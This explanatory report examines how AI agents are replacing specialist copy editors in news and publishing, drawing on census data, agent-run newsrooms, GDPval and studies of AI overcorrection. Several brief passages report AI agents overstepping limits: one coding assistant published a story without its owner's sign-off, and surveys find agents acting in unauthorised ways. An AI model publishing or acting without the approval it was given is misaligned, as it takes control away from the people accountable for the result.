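# Replacing specialist editors with AI agents: automation and jobs in media and publishing

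## What do specialist editors do, and how had their jobs changed before generative AI?

Specialist editors prepare other people's writing for publication. Copy editors, called sub-editors at British newspapers and *secrétaires de rédaction* at French ones, correct, check and cut texts and get them ready to print or post. Other specialists choose books, help authors rebuild them, or read the finished pages for mistakes. Since November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, publishers have had easy access to generative AI, software that writes and rewrites text on request. Some have since handed copy editing and rewriting to AI agents, which carry out tasks of several steps by themselves, and a few have tried to abolish the editors' jobs. Those jobs were already changing, and their number was falling, long before 2022.

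### One article, from reporter to reader

In early 2017, when The New York Times was about to dismantle its editing system, Liz Spayd explained how it worked in *A Hard Look at Times Editing in the Digital Era*. Spayd was the paper's public editor, an in-house critic who wrote on readers' behalf. A story went first to a "backfielder", known at other papers as an assigning editor, who assigned stories and gave them their heaviest edit. This could include reframing or rewriting the story, looking for holes, and questioning sources and facts. Next, a copy editor read it with fresh eyes for spelling, grammar, clarity, the paper's stylebook and anything that seemed off, and usually wrote the headline. A photo editor picked a picture somewhere along the way. Then the "slot", the head of the copy desk (the team of copy editors), read the story quickly and sometimes wrote a better headline.

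A routine story could go through just three editors. One meant for the front page might go through six or more, up to the paper's top editors. Few publications could afford this many editors, and at small ones a single editor may do everything.

John Russial, a journalism professor and former Philadelphia Inquirer journalist, made the case for separate copy editors in an essay for Poynter (2017), an American institute that trains journalists. Assigning editors attend to a story's focus, completeness and organisation, while copy editors attend to detail and take a second look at structure, fairness and legal risk. Russial cared most about copy editors' independence. Because they are outside the team that produced the story, they can ask the awkward questions a reader would ask.

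### The job as a bundle of tasks

Economists who study automation treat a job as a bundle of tasks, meaning kinds of work that an employer could in principle give to someone else. A copy editor has seven tasks and a share in an eighth, based on the lists in Prospects' *Press sub-editor*, a British careers guide, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Editors*.

The editor corrects spelling, grammar and punctuation, and fixes any sentence that a reader would have to read twice. The editor also applies house style, the publication's own rules on matters such as titles, numbers and foreign names. There are facts and names to check too, which in the council story include how the contractor spells its name, whether the vote was on Tuesday, and whether the sums in the third and ninth paragraphs agree. Checking for legal risk, including breach of copyright, is a separate task. If the story hints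 that a councillor took money, the editor has to ask whether the paper could defend the hint against a claim for libel, which is a published false statement that damages someone's reputation. Then the editor cuts the text to length (or, less often, pads it), writes the headline, the captions and the short introduction under the headline, and on many papers also lays out the page.

The eighth task is deciding whether to publish, and specialist editors do only a small part of it. Executive editors generally have the final say, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. But lower-ranking editors have some of the responsibility in practice. A routine story at the Times could go out after the slot's quick read, and *Sub-editor*, from the Scottish careers guide My World of Work, lists sending completed pages to the printers among a sub-editor's duties.

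An editor needs little more than the text and a rule book to handle language, style and length. To check facts and legal questions, the editor has to consult records, the reporter and sometimes a lawyer. Copy editors also catch some problems that fit no list and involve no misspelling or factual error. Spayd described a Times feature that used 11 portraits to convey how Americans were feeling. Only one of the people portrayed was a woman, and nobody noticed until the story reached a copy editor.

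Copy editing is easy to confuse with neighbouring jobs. A proofreader works later, on the "proof", the text in its final layout. CMOS Shop Talk's *Proofreading versus Copyediting* (2015), from the blog of the Chicago Manual of Style, describes proofreading as a rather mechanical check, not an edit, to confirm that the typesetting matches the edited text and that the last corrections introduced no new errors. Proofs often still contain errors because a text can change a great deal during editing and layout, according to the Chartered Institute of Editing and Proofreading, a British professional body (CIEP, 2024). Book publishing adds two roles at the start. A commissioning editor (in America an acquisitions editor) decides which books to take on, or recommends them to the publisher, and negotiates the contracts. A developmental editor then works with the author on the book's structure and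 argument. Copy editing comes only after that. UC San Diego Extended Studies, which teaches copy editing, warns that self-publishing authors often ask for proofreading when they need copy editing.

O*NET OnLine, the US government's database of occupations, puts newspaper copy editors, sports editors and acquisitions editors into one occupation, "Editors". Virginia Career VIEW lists proofreaders separately, under *Proofreaders and Copy Markers*. The national total for editors, 105,000 jobs in 2025, could therefore hold steady even if copy editing jobs disappeared and commissioning jobs grew by the same number.

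### Automation, augmentation, displacement, exposure

Automation means a machine does a task that a worker used to do. By 2017, computers could flag spelling mistakes and plagiarism that only human editors had caught before (Poynter, 2017). Augmentation means a machine makes workers more productive at tasks they still do. For example, a copy editor with a spell-checker reads faster but still decides whether an odd spelling is an error or somebody's name.

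The same tool can augment a copy editor's work or reduce the need for it, depending on who uses it. Marc Lavallee of the Knight Foundation, a large funder of journalism, remarked in *Elimination of copy desks signals industry reprioritization* (Lyons, 2023) that copy editors "and others" now had tools for bringing text into house style. A reporter with such a tool may have a reason to skip the copy editor.

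Displacement is the loss of jobs, hours or pay because a machine has taken over tasks. If a magazine cuts its copy desk from six people to five because software now writes its headlines, it has displaced one editor. Automation doesn't have to cause displacement, since the magazine could instead keep all six and have them check more facts.

Exposure is a score for how many of a job's tasks AI could do or speed up. O*NET lists 22 tasks for editors, from correcting punctuation to hiring writers. If a researcher judged that AI could do or speed up 11 of them, the simplest score would be one half, whether publishers later dismissed editors, kept them or hired more.

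### Page layout moves to the copy desk

Newspaper editors' jobs changed in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when newspapers adopted "pagination", in which an editor builds the page on a computer screen with page-layout software. Printers had previously assembled the pages in a workshop called the "back shop". Pagination automated the printers' work but gave copy editors an extra task. Russial (2002) judged that it certainly saved newspapers money overall but typically took more time in the newsroom. He estimated that newspapers needed about one more person for every five editors who spent much of their time on page design. Some papers hired more staff, but he argued that the editing of text was likely to suffer at those that did not.

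In the mid-1990s a few regional papers, including the Wichita Eagle and the Minneapolis Star Tribune, broke up their copy desks and moved the editors onto teams with reporters. They hoped to gain expertise, improve relations between editors and reporters, and get reporters to edit their own work. Staff tensions did ease. But by Russial's account in Poynter, too many mistakes reached print, headlines got worse, and some of the papers soon began rebuilding their copy desks. Russial openly favors copy desks, and his essay gives no error counts. Still, papers that had hoped to save money on their copy desks are unlikely to have paid to restore them without a reason.

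### Money, hubs and the newsroom census

After that, copy desks shrank mostly because of financial pressure. *The Changing Newsroom* (Marshall, 2008) surveyed senior editors at 259 American dailies and found that 59% of the papers had cut full-time newsroom staff within three years, mainly for financial reasons. Among papers with a circulation above 100,000, 85% had. Managers tried to spare reporting. David Boardman, a former executive editor of the Seattle Times, told Poynter (2014) that copy editing and layout had taken a larger part of the cuts there and at many other papers. WNYC Studios reported that the Washington Post had cut its copy editing staff roughly in half by 2009. Newspaper chains also outsourced the work or moved it into shared hubs, central offices that edit and lay out pages for many titles. British publishers did the same, and Prospects warns would-be sub-editors about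 it.

The best head counts come from the newsroom census that the American Society of News Editors started in 1978. The society's *Total and minority newsroom employment declines in 2011* (2012) reports that 985 of 1,386 dailies responded that year and that the society estimated the figures for the rest from papers of similar size. The table below adds the figures for men and women from the American Press Institute's *How many men and women were in each newsroom job over time?* The years shown are release years, so the 2012 census describes 2011.

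| Census | Whom the editor column covers | Copy and layout editors | Reporters | All newsroom staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | copy and layout editors | 10,901 | 25,593 | 56,393 |
| 2006 | the same | 10,425 | 24,170 | 53,562 |
| 2007 | online producers added | 11,159 | 24,286 | 55,045 |
| 2011 | the same | 7,996 | 18,523 | 41,608 |
| 2012 | copy editors, producers and designers | 8,866 | 18,091 | 40,566 |
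| 2015 | the same | 6,967 | 15,155 | 32,875 |

The definition of the editor column changes twice, so only years with the same definition can be compared fairly. Little changed up to 2006. Between 2007 and 2011, the number of editors fell by 28% and the number of reporters by 24%. From 2012, copy editors can be separated from producers and designers. The census counted 5,675 copy editors in 2012 and 4,090 in 2015, according to the American Press Institute's *How did racial representation vary across newsroom roles in 2015?* That is a drop of 28%, compared with 16% for reporters.

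An often-repeated comparison overstates the loss of copy editors. Poynter reported that their number fell by nearly half, from 10,676 in 2002 to 5,675 in 2012, but the first count includes layout editors and the second leaves out some 3,200 producers and designers.

The census also has weaknesses. It covers only daily newspapers. By 2015 its response rate had dropped to 43.8%, according to Poynter (2015), and the society was unsure whether it had found all the hubs. Some of the copy editors missing from the table had presumably moved to a hub, or had their work taken over by someone there. Partly for this reason, the society stopped estimating totals in 2016, and Adam Maksl, who ran the survey, told Poynter (2016) that the numbers "were always just an approximation". Even so, the number of copy editors clearly fell, and the steep part of the fall began about fifteen years before ChatGPT.

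### The New York Times closes its copy desk

In May 2017 the two top editors of The New York Times, Dean Baquet and Joe Kahn, told staff that the free-standing copy desk was a leftover from the days of print. "It is costly and slows us down," they wrote in a memo quoted in The Outline's *The revolution will not be proofread* (2017). They were replacing it with a "strong desk". According to the memo in Poynter (2017), this would merge the jobs of backfielder and copy editor, and the merged editors would take a story from first draft to a version ready for digital publication. Copy editors who wanted to stay had to apply for the new posts, a process they called humiliating in a letter reproduced in the NewsGuild of New York's *Copy Editors Stand Up to the New York Times* (2017).

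More than 100 editors, mostly from the copy desk, applied for new positions. A majority got one, and the others had until 20 July to consider a buyout (Poynter, 2017). The Outline reported a cut from 109 copy editors to fifty-some posts, and at least 81 buyout applications across the company.

Baquet and Kahn insisted that they were ending the copy desk at the Times, not copy editing. They were right that the work would continue, since someone still had to correct the grammar and check the names, but a separate reader would no longer do it. In their reply to the union, which Poynter (2017) printed in full, they cited fewer layers, faster production, more visual journalism, a larger role for reporters, and limited money that they preferred to spend on recruiting talent. They did not argue that software could now do the copy editors' work, so the loss of about half the desk's posts was not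 displacement in the sense used here.

A fall in the number of copy editors after 2022 is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that AI replaced them. At the rate recorded in the 2012 to 2015 censuses, about 10% a year, more than a quarter of copy editors would go every three years without AI. Showing that AI had an effect would require a steeper fall than before, a fall concentrated in the tasks that the systems can do, or evidence from inside a company that it gave those tasks to a machine. AI may still contribute to a decline that began before it, since managers who have wanted a smaller copy desk for years may use the new software to get one.

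The Texas Tribune, a nonprofit news organisation, laid off 11 people, including its whole copy desk, on 23 August 2023, nine months after the release of ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Sonal Shah, cited an unsteady economy, a changing media industry and "the pressures of technology". Lyons, who reported on the layoffs, found no direct link between technology and these cuts or the earlier ones at The New York Times.

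## How do AI agents carry out editorial work?

By 2026, software could take a story from a reporter's raw text to a published page with no person in between. Such systems use a language model, like the one behind ChatGPT, which is a program trained on a huge amount of text to predict what comes next and then trained further to follow instructions. The model takes in text and returns text, while ordinary code handles tasks such as fetching the article, looking things up and posting the result. The French publisher Infopro Digital tried to replace its copy editors with an AI tool. Other outlets have used agents from the start and never had a copy desk.

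### From raw text to published page

Suppose a reporter files a story about a council that is about to award a building contract. The code first assembles a request for the model, containing the reporter's text, the publication's style guide, and instructions such as "correct errors, change as little as possible and leave quotations alone". If the style guide is long, the model may apply some rules and miss others, so the code can search the guide first and send only the rules relevant to this story, such as those on councillors' titles and sums of money.

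The model then returns corrections or a rewrite. For corrections, it lists each faulty passage with a replacement, and an editor can go through the list like tracked changes. A rewrite is riskier because the model writes out the whole article again and may alter sentences that were fine. "The council may pay up to £2 million" can come back as "The council will pay £2 million". Code can compare the two versions and stop the story if the new one contains a name, number or quotation that the old one did not. That check would miss the change from "may pay up to" to "will pay", because £2 million appears in both versions.

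The system sends the model a second request, to list the factual claims in the text and flag those that need checking. The model can check some claims against the text itself, such as whether the sums in two paragraphs agree. It may also have learned the spelling of a famous company's name in training. But its training can't have included yesterday's vote, and may have included very little about a small local builder. To check claims about these, the system needs tools, which are functions in its code that the model can call, such as a web search or a query to the company register. The model writes the query, and the code runs it and includes the result in the next request to the model.

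Another request produces the headline, captions and short introduction, and perhaps a newsletter summary. McClatchy, an American newspaper chain, has a "content scaling agent" that turns one story into several versions. Code can count the characters in a headline and request a new one if it is too long.

The last step is the decision to publish. A person may read the result and approve it, or the code may apply a rule, such as publishing a story if it scores above 80 out of 100 and has no flagged claims still open. If the score also comes from a language model, one model's output determines whether another's is good enough.

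### Single requests, agents and teams

A journalist who pastes a paragraph into a chatbot and asks for corrections makes a single request, then decides what to do with the answer and what to ask next. If code runs all the steps above in a row, the system carries out a whole task by itself, which is enough for many people to call it an agent.

Videofy, a tool from the Scandinavian media group Schibsted, turns articles into short videos. Twipe, a company that sells software to news publishers, calls Videofy an agent system rather than mere automation because it chooses which stories deserve a video, coordinates several tools and works within a feedback loop. Editors still approve each video before publication.

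In a fixed chain, a programmer sets the order of steps in advance. In an agent in the stricter sense, the model chooses each step as the work proceeds. The code gives the model a goal and a list of tools, runs the tool it selects, and returns the result, repeating this until the work is finished or the loop reaches a limit on steps or cost. In the council story, a search of the register might turn up two builders with similar names. A fixed chain with one search would stop there, but an agent could open the council's minutes, find which builder was bidding, and correct the spelling.

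Agents' freedom to act makes them less predictable. Nearly half of information security executives report that AI agents have behaved in unintended or unauthorised ways, according to Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, an American think tank.

A team of agents is several of these loops with different instructions, such as one that writes and one that checks the result for errors. This resembles a copy desk, but the independence that Russial valued in copy editors is harder to achieve. Starting the checking agent without the writing agent's instructions and notes helps. If both run on the same model, though, they are likely to have the same gaps in knowledge, and the checker may approve a false statement by the writer.

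### Newsrooms run mainly by agents

A database kept by the Ukrainian journalist Katya Gorchinskaya lists about 30 outlets worldwide that have built their work around AI. Kahn (2026), in *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents*, interviewed the people behind five of them for the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford. Their agents both write and edit news, taking on tasks of reporters as well as copy editors. Most of Kahn's figures come from the founders. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news*, a summary drafted with AI, notes that Kahn did not audit the outlets' accuracy.

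The best-known example is RuntimeWire, an American technology site that Ryan Merket founded in May 2026. At Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas, OpenAI described how more than 1,200 of its agents had worked together to hack Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Merket, who was not there, obtained a transcript and fed it to his system, whose agents compared it with official materials, existing incident records and information about the speakers. Merket himself judged the disclosure newsworthy. The first version of the story went online about six minutes after he entered the transcript, and about three hours before Wired's story. Those six minutes cover research, drafting and checking, but not spotting the session, finding the transcript or the months of work on the system.

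Merket does more of the work than the word "agent-run" suggests. Salkever's *What if agentic AI is better at the news than humans* reports that about half of RuntimeWire's stories begin with something he spotted, and that over a recent month he made the final decision on roughly six in ten. The rest went out under rules he had written. The site published nearly 2,000 articles in its first few months and costs about $100 a day to run, which is very roughly 20 stories a day at $5 each. That excludes any pay for Merket, who says he works 14 to 16 hours a day. Salkever, an enthusiast who works for the Agentic AI Foundation, calls the prose "high-quality slop" and finds it plain but useful.

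Nicholas De Leon, a Consumer Reports reporter, runs Tucson Daily Brief in his spare time. His software transcribes the audio of town meetings in Arizona, and a language model drafts a report from the transcript. He checks the draft against the transcript, corrects it and approves it. He estimates that the drafts are about 90% ready for publication. The transcription tends to get Spanish names wrong, which is a serious fault in Tucson. The system covers four municipalities for about $40 a month in AI costs, according to TWiT's *Building an AI-Driven Local Newspaper*, an AI-generated page that a person reviewed.

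Accounts differ on how much De Leon checks. Monroy, in *Catalina man uses AI, journalism skills to create free Tucson news site*, reports that he checks the facts two or three times before anything appears and writes or edits half the site himself. But The Sam Ellis Show's *The Newsroom They’re Trying to Build* (2026) reports that nobody reads the finished morning roundup of other outlets' news before it goes out. The show's host is an AI system working under human editors, and its article draws on correspondence with De Leon. Most likely, he checks the meeting reports closely and leaves the roundup to the software.

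At *Journal Métro* in Montreal, editor-in-chief Olivier Robichaud is the only human the outlet has hired. He verifies every AI draft before publication, so the outlet can publish only as much as one person can verify. The Indian news site Scroll also requires human review, which limits how much AI-assisted material it can publish, according to a speaker in the Reuters Institute's *AI and the Future of News 2025*.

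The Croatian site Moj Kraj draws on more than 2,000 sources to produce machine-written drafts covering over 124 localities. It scores each draft for neutrality and other qualities, and only 20 to 30 of about 100 drafts a day clear the threshold. Discarding machine drafts costs very little, whereas no publisher could afford to throw away three-quarters of what its staff wrote.

Redazione Zero, an Italian general-news site, has the least human involvement of the five. Every morning two agents, one using an OpenAI model and the other an Anthropic model, gather news independently. After automated checks, the system selects and writes stories according to a public charter. Separate AI verifiers can block an article, and a final agent writes an editorial explaining the day's choices. The publisher, Emilio Salmeri, sets the rules and decides on corrections and withdrawals after publication, but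 he approves no story in advance. Readers can challenge an article and are due an answer within 48 hours. The site had published four corrections by October 2026, one of them involving a misread fact-check. That number is small, but it includes only errors that somebody noticed and reported.

Companies now sell this way of working to others. Columbia Journalism Review's *Automating local news* reported in December 2026 that the start-up Daily News supplies the software for 45 town papers in the United States. Thirty-four have a human editor, who can choose how many of the decisions to make, and 11 carry the label "Automated edition: this paper has no local editor yet". Editors pay at least $299 a month. One of them, a part-time contracts attorney, spends four to six hours a day running papers for San Jose, San Francisco and Oakland. In Italy, ProofPress says its system can automate a newsroom's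 entire workflow, according to Rusconi's *AI agents and cryptographic hashes*.

### Which of the editor's tasks do the agents do?

Here are the copy editor's seven tasks, plus the decision to publish, set against what these systems do.

| Editor's task | What the system does | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling, grammar, clarity | Corrects or rewrites the text | A check that the meaning has survived |
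| House style | Applies the style guide | A ruling on cases the guide leaves out |
| Cutting to length | Shortens to a set number of words | Sometimes, knowledge of what local readers need |
| Headlines, captions, introductions | Writes as many versions as asked | For captions, who is in the picture |
| Page layout | Puts the text into a template | Design choices, mostly in print |
| Facts and names | Flags claims and looks for sources | A source that settles the point |
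| Legal risk | Flags risky passages | The reporter's evidence, and sometimes a lawyer |
| Deciding to publish | Applies a rule or a score | A person who answers for the result |

The systems cover the first five tasks, though not necessarily as well as a specialist would. In fact-checking and legal review, they often produce output that looks like an editor's work but doesn't achieve the same result.

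When an agent flags a claim, somebody still has to check it. Attaching a source helps, but the source may be wrong. In November 2026 Moj Kraj published an obituary of a film educator. Two sources disagreed about whether he had died on a Friday or a Saturday. The software matched the story to the source that gave Friday and missed the other. The site's publisher, Tihomir Jauk, corrected the obituary after the Croatian Film Association contacted the site. A careful copy editor looks for evidence against a sentence as well as for it. An agent can be instructed to do the same, but its search has to find both sources, and a person or a program then has to find out which is right.

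Agents can check facts more reliably when the evidence is digital. RuntimeWire reported that Anthropic was working on an unannounced meeting recorder, basing the story on code inside Anthropic's desktop application. It listed the versions it had examined and the tests that had failed, so that others could repeat the work. This is proper checking because it relies on a source outside the text. RuntimeWire has not disclosed how much of this work Merket did himself and how much he left to agents.

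Many facts are available only from people. When De Leon wanted to know whether the retailer Costco was coming to Oro Valley, near Tucson, he asked the town, the developer and the company, and the town confirmed that it was in talks. He used AI to help write the story but made the calls himself. In *The bots can write. Nobody will talk*, Pachal (2026) reports that at least five AI agents applied when his publication, The Media Copilot, advertised for a freelance writer. They wrote better than one might expect, but the ones that tried to report did worse because sources ignored them.

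At his video-game site The Raytrace, De Leon has also let software decide when to email a company. It sent two requests about the same story to a game company's merchandise help desk, and a third about a story he had already dropped. He added checks for a press address and for requests still open. If the model cannot settle these points, the email now stays in drafts.

Legal risk is harder still to check. A model can flag a sentence that might be libellous, but whether the newspaper could defend it depends on documents and witnesses that the text may not mention. Redazione Zero avoids much of the problem by banning crime and court reporting, and it also limits health coverage. Copyright ought to be easier, since computers could already flag plagiarism by 2017, but Nota, a company that makes AI tools for newsrooms, shut its AI-generated local news sites amid a plagiarism case that Poynter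 reported. Nota's Josh Brandau told Poynter that the stories were supposed to draw on public information, not other outlets' work, and that the sites were "live experiments" that Nota had never meant the public to see.

Merket puts his own name on every RuntimeWire article because a rule can release a story but can't be held accountable for it. By contrast, a site covering the Italian province of Ferrara presented "Martina Fogli", who does not exist, as its local correspondent. *Anche a Ferrara la giornalista virtuale che firma le notizie* (2026) reports that the Italian journalists' union complained to the communications regulator.

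A system that requires a person's approval can still fail if the software can publish without it. By De Leon's account, his coding assistant once put a feature about planned school closures online although he had not signed off on it. One of the schools it named was no longer on the district's list. He withdrew the feature and posted a replacement at the same address, with no note about the earlier version. The assistant now needs his explicit approval before it changes anything that readers can see.

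## How well does AI edit compared with a specialist?

In September 2025 OpenAI published GDPval, a test that compares AI models with experienced professionals on real work tasks. Its 44 occupations include "Editors" and "News analysts, reporters, and journalists". At first the best model won or tied just under half of its comparisons, and by April 2026 the best one won or tied more than four in five. But GDPval does not measure copy editing specifically. A copy editor has to correct errors without changing anything else, and in direct tests models have trouble leaving correct text alone.

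### GDPval: professionals judge blind

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write tasks from their own jobs. Each task consists of a request, usually some reference files, and the finished product a client or manager would expect. A model gets the same request and files. Another professional from the same occupation then compares the two products without knowing which is which, and rates the model's as better, as good or worse. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

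The blinding is imperfect, because graders may recognise a model's habits, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71% of the time.

The results for single occupations rest on very few tasks, since the public part of GDPval has only five per occupation. Each model attempted each task three times and three graders judged each attempt, which makes 45 comparisons, all on the same five tasks. A model that happens to be good at one of the five can gain 20 percentage points. *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports that Claude Opus 4.1 matched or outpaced people on tasks that account for much of an editor's work, a finding subject to the same caution. The article also names software developers and government grants specialists, but not reporters. The occupation "Editors"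 covers more than copy editors, so a good score there does not necessarily mean good copy editing.

The results by file type suggest the opposite. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 won only 14% of the comparisons on plain-text work and GPT-5 22%, whereas Claude won 46% on PDFs and 48% on slide presentations. The Decoder suspects that graders reward neat layout, which plain text can't offer. That would count against models as copy editors, who work mostly with text. But plain-text tasks make up less than a fifth of the total and come from many occupations, so the 14% doesn't measure editing ability either.

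Overall scores have risen quickly. Claude Opus 4.1 led the first round with 47.6% wins and ties against people. A 2026 conference poster on *GDPval* put the top model at roughly 74%. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gave 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The newest ranking, *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, involves no humans. It compares models with one another on the GDPval tasks and computes chess-style Elo ratings. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866 points and Meta's Muse Wonder Full follows with 1857, but the gap is well within the margin of error. All of the top 15 came out in July 2026 or later, so the best models would presumably beat GPT-5.5's score against people. An AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, judged an earlier version of this ranking, according to *Independent AI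 testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*.

### What GDPval leaves out

A GDPval request contains everything the model needs, and the model gets one attempt. Patwardhan and colleagues left out work that depends on unwritten knowledge or on talking to other people, which would rule out an editor calling a reporter to ask what a sentence means. To test how much the full briefing helped, they cut the requests to 42% of their length, dropping hints such as where in the files to find the data. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context.

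A win rate also counts every loss the same, whether the model's version was a little dull or dangerously wrong. When other experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost, about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic". Much of a copy editor's value comes from catching the rare sentence that would bring a libel claim, and a model could win 85% of comparisons and still be poor at catching such sentences. Nobody in the test is held responsible for the result, either.

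Nor does a high win rate save as much time as it seems to. Patwardhan and colleagues found that an average task took a professional 404 minutes and that checking a model's attempt took 109. GPT-5 needed about 5 minutes and won 39% of the time. Suppose the professional checks one attempt and redoes the task whenever the model's version is not better. The expected time is then

5 + 109 + (0.61 × 404) ≈ 360 minutes,

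a saving of only 11%. With GPT-5.5's 84.9% in the same formula, counting ties as good enough, the total drops to about 175 minutes. Checking then takes up more than 60% of the time. These are averages over all 44 occupations, and a short news story would take far less of everything, but the proportions show how quickly the human share turns into review.

### A paragraph to edit

Copy editing differs from most GDPval tasks because the product already exists and is mostly fine. Here is a passage from the council story, with mistakes of several kinds:

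> The planning comittee voted 5–3 on Tuesday to award the £2 million contract to Harlow & Sons. All nine members voted. "We was promised this two years ago," said the chair, Jane Mears, whose brother-in-law works for the firm.

A model can correct "comittee" from the text alone, and it can change an amount to "£2m" if the style guide prescribes that form. If an article says a nine-member committee voted 5–3, the model can detect that the votes add up to eight, but it can't determine from the text which figure, if any, is wrong. The vote may have been 5–4 or 6–3, or one member may have abstained.

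Suppose the builder is really called Harlowe & Sons and the committee met on Monday. The passage contains no sign of either mistake, so a model without access to the company register or the council's minutes will miss both, as would a human editor who didn't check those records.

"We was" in the quotation is bad grammar, but if Mears said it, a model that changes it to "We were" has altered her words, which many newspapers forbid. The final clause is grammatical and possibly true, but it hints at corruption, so whether the paper can print it depends on what the reporter knows and can prove.

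### Correcting errors and leaving the rest alone

The first of these tasks has a research field of its own, grammatical error correction. Researchers give a system sentences containing errors and compare its changes with those of human annotators. Precision is the share of the system's changes that the annotators also made. Recall is the share of the annotators' corrections that the system found. The usual summary score combines them:

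F0.5 = (1.25 × precision × recall) / (0.25 × precision + recall)

The formula gives precision more weight, so a needless change lowers the score more than a missed error does. That suits copy editing fairly well, although a newspaper would also care about missed errors.

Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a standard collection of sentences, most of them by learners of English. When simply told to fix spelling and grammar, the models changed too much. Precision was often below 45%, meaning that annotators had not made more than half of the models' changes. The models typically swapped synonyms or polished phrasing in sentences that were already correct. Some of those changes may have been harmless, since a sentence can have more than one good correction.

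Stricter instructions made the models miss more errors. Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, had 45.3% precision and 46.9% recall with the plain instruction. When it was told to make minimal edits and not to paraphrase, its precision rose to 56.4% but its recall fell to 27.6%, so it missed nearly three in four errors.

Karpo and Chernodub then had an AI agent improve the instructions one change at a time, keeping a change only if it raised the score on practice sentences. Most of the changes it kept were narrow rules with exceptions, such as when to leave a comma alone. The instructions for Google's models included an example sentence that needed no correction. Sending several sentences in one request also reduced needless edits, though the researchers could only guess why. With these methods combined, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.32 on the final test, compared with 78.70 for the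 best single model trained specially for the job. Claude Sonnet 4.5, given a simple request for minimal edits, had scored 64.91 in earlier work.

Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026), in *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, instead collected several outputs for the same sentence and kept only the corrections that enough of them shared. In tests covering seven languages, quality then stayed stable however the instructions were worded. Both studies suggest that much of the difference between good and bad AI editing comes from how people set up the system. A journalist who pastes a story into a chatbot and types "correct this" gets much worse editing than the same model can produce.

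News copy is harder to edit than these sentences in one respect, because competent reporters make fewer errors than learners. *CLFEC* (2026) tested models on paragraphs of Chinese professional writing that contained both language and factual errors, and found that precision fell as errors became rarer. Where nothing was obviously wrong, the models often reworded the text despite explicit instructions not to, giving reasons such as "more formal". Needless changes therefore make up the largest share of a model's edits when the copy is clean, and an editor who has to check them will question whether the tool is useful.

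Human specialists change less than AI models do. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026) compared how people and models revised draft translations written by humans. The people changed 52.2% of the segments, and the models changed between 87% and 99%. The models included openly available ones from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3 families, and stronger models may change less. Revising translations also differs from copy editing, though the temptation to rewrite is the same.

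Researchers have studied house style less. *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025) tested whether models could format legal citations according to the Bluebook, the standard American guide. A typical wrong answer needed dozens of single-character changes to comply, and in rare cases the errors were bad enough to stop a reader finding the source. An editor who checks the output only for stray hyphens would therefore miss the typical mistake.

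### Changes of meaning and voice

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that needless AI edits often change a text's meaning. The study used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT. An expert had commented on each essay, and the student had then revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from expanding the essay to correcting only its grammar.

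One student concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, which was supposed to correct the grammar, changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion that America was not ready, so the sentence contradicted itself. The model also dropped "perhaps" and added a condition about production costs to the previous sentence. An automated check that compares names, numbers and quotations before and after the edit would have missed these errors.

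The models also changed the writers' voices. Even when told to make only necessary corrections, they cut the number of pronouns by 31% to 56% and raised the number of adjectives by 40% to 87%. The students' own general revisions typically changed the share of each kind of word by less than 5%. The models' versions also shifted in the same direction, from "I" and personal anecdote towards formal, impersonal prose. A publisher that edits all its columnists with one model could expect them to start sounding alike.

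The experiment is a harsh test because it used small, cheap models rather than the strongest of their time. It also gave them the expert's comments on how to improve the essay even when the instruction was to correct only the grammar, which may have encouraged them to do more. The human comparison is with students revising their own essays, not with copy editors, who have good reason to be careful with someone else's argument. Even so, publishers often choose cheap models for routine work, and reversing a text's conclusion is a serious editing error.

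People who edit AI drafts can restore some of the voice, but not all of it. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants edited AI drafts towards their own style. The edited drafts varied more than the raw ones, but were still closer to AI-generated text than to the participants' unaided writing. They also resembled other participants' edited drafts more than their own authors' unaided writing. Some publishers now give rewriting jobs to AI, and an editor who polishes those drafts is likely to leave much the same traces of AI writing as another editor would.

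### False facts and long chains of edits

A grammar test would not show whether a model catches the builder's misspelt name. *CLFEC* is a closer test, because its paragraphs contain factual errors and the systems could search for evidence. When a system corrected the language first and checked the facts afterwards, it made more needless changes than it did in a single pass. The second pass also often found the right evidence but failed to match it to a sentence that the first pass had reworded.

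Doing both in one request worked better and took one fewer call to the model. An agent that planned its own searches, running on DeepSeek-V3.2, did better still, gaining 2.86 points in precision and 1.28 points in the share of factual errors it found. Its main advantage was in settling conflicts between sources, such as the one behind Moj Kraj's faulty obituary. These gains are modest, though, and they depend on the evidence being somewhere the agent can search.

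Models can also add false material. In GDPval, all the models tested sometimes made up data or miscalculated. Code that compares the original with the edited version would catch an invented quotation, but not a false sentence without any names, numbers or quotations.

The risk grows with every rewrite. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested models on edits that can be undone. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense and then merge them again. A perfect model would return the original. The researchers ran ten of these round trips (20 edits) on real documents from 52 fields and scored how much of the content survived.

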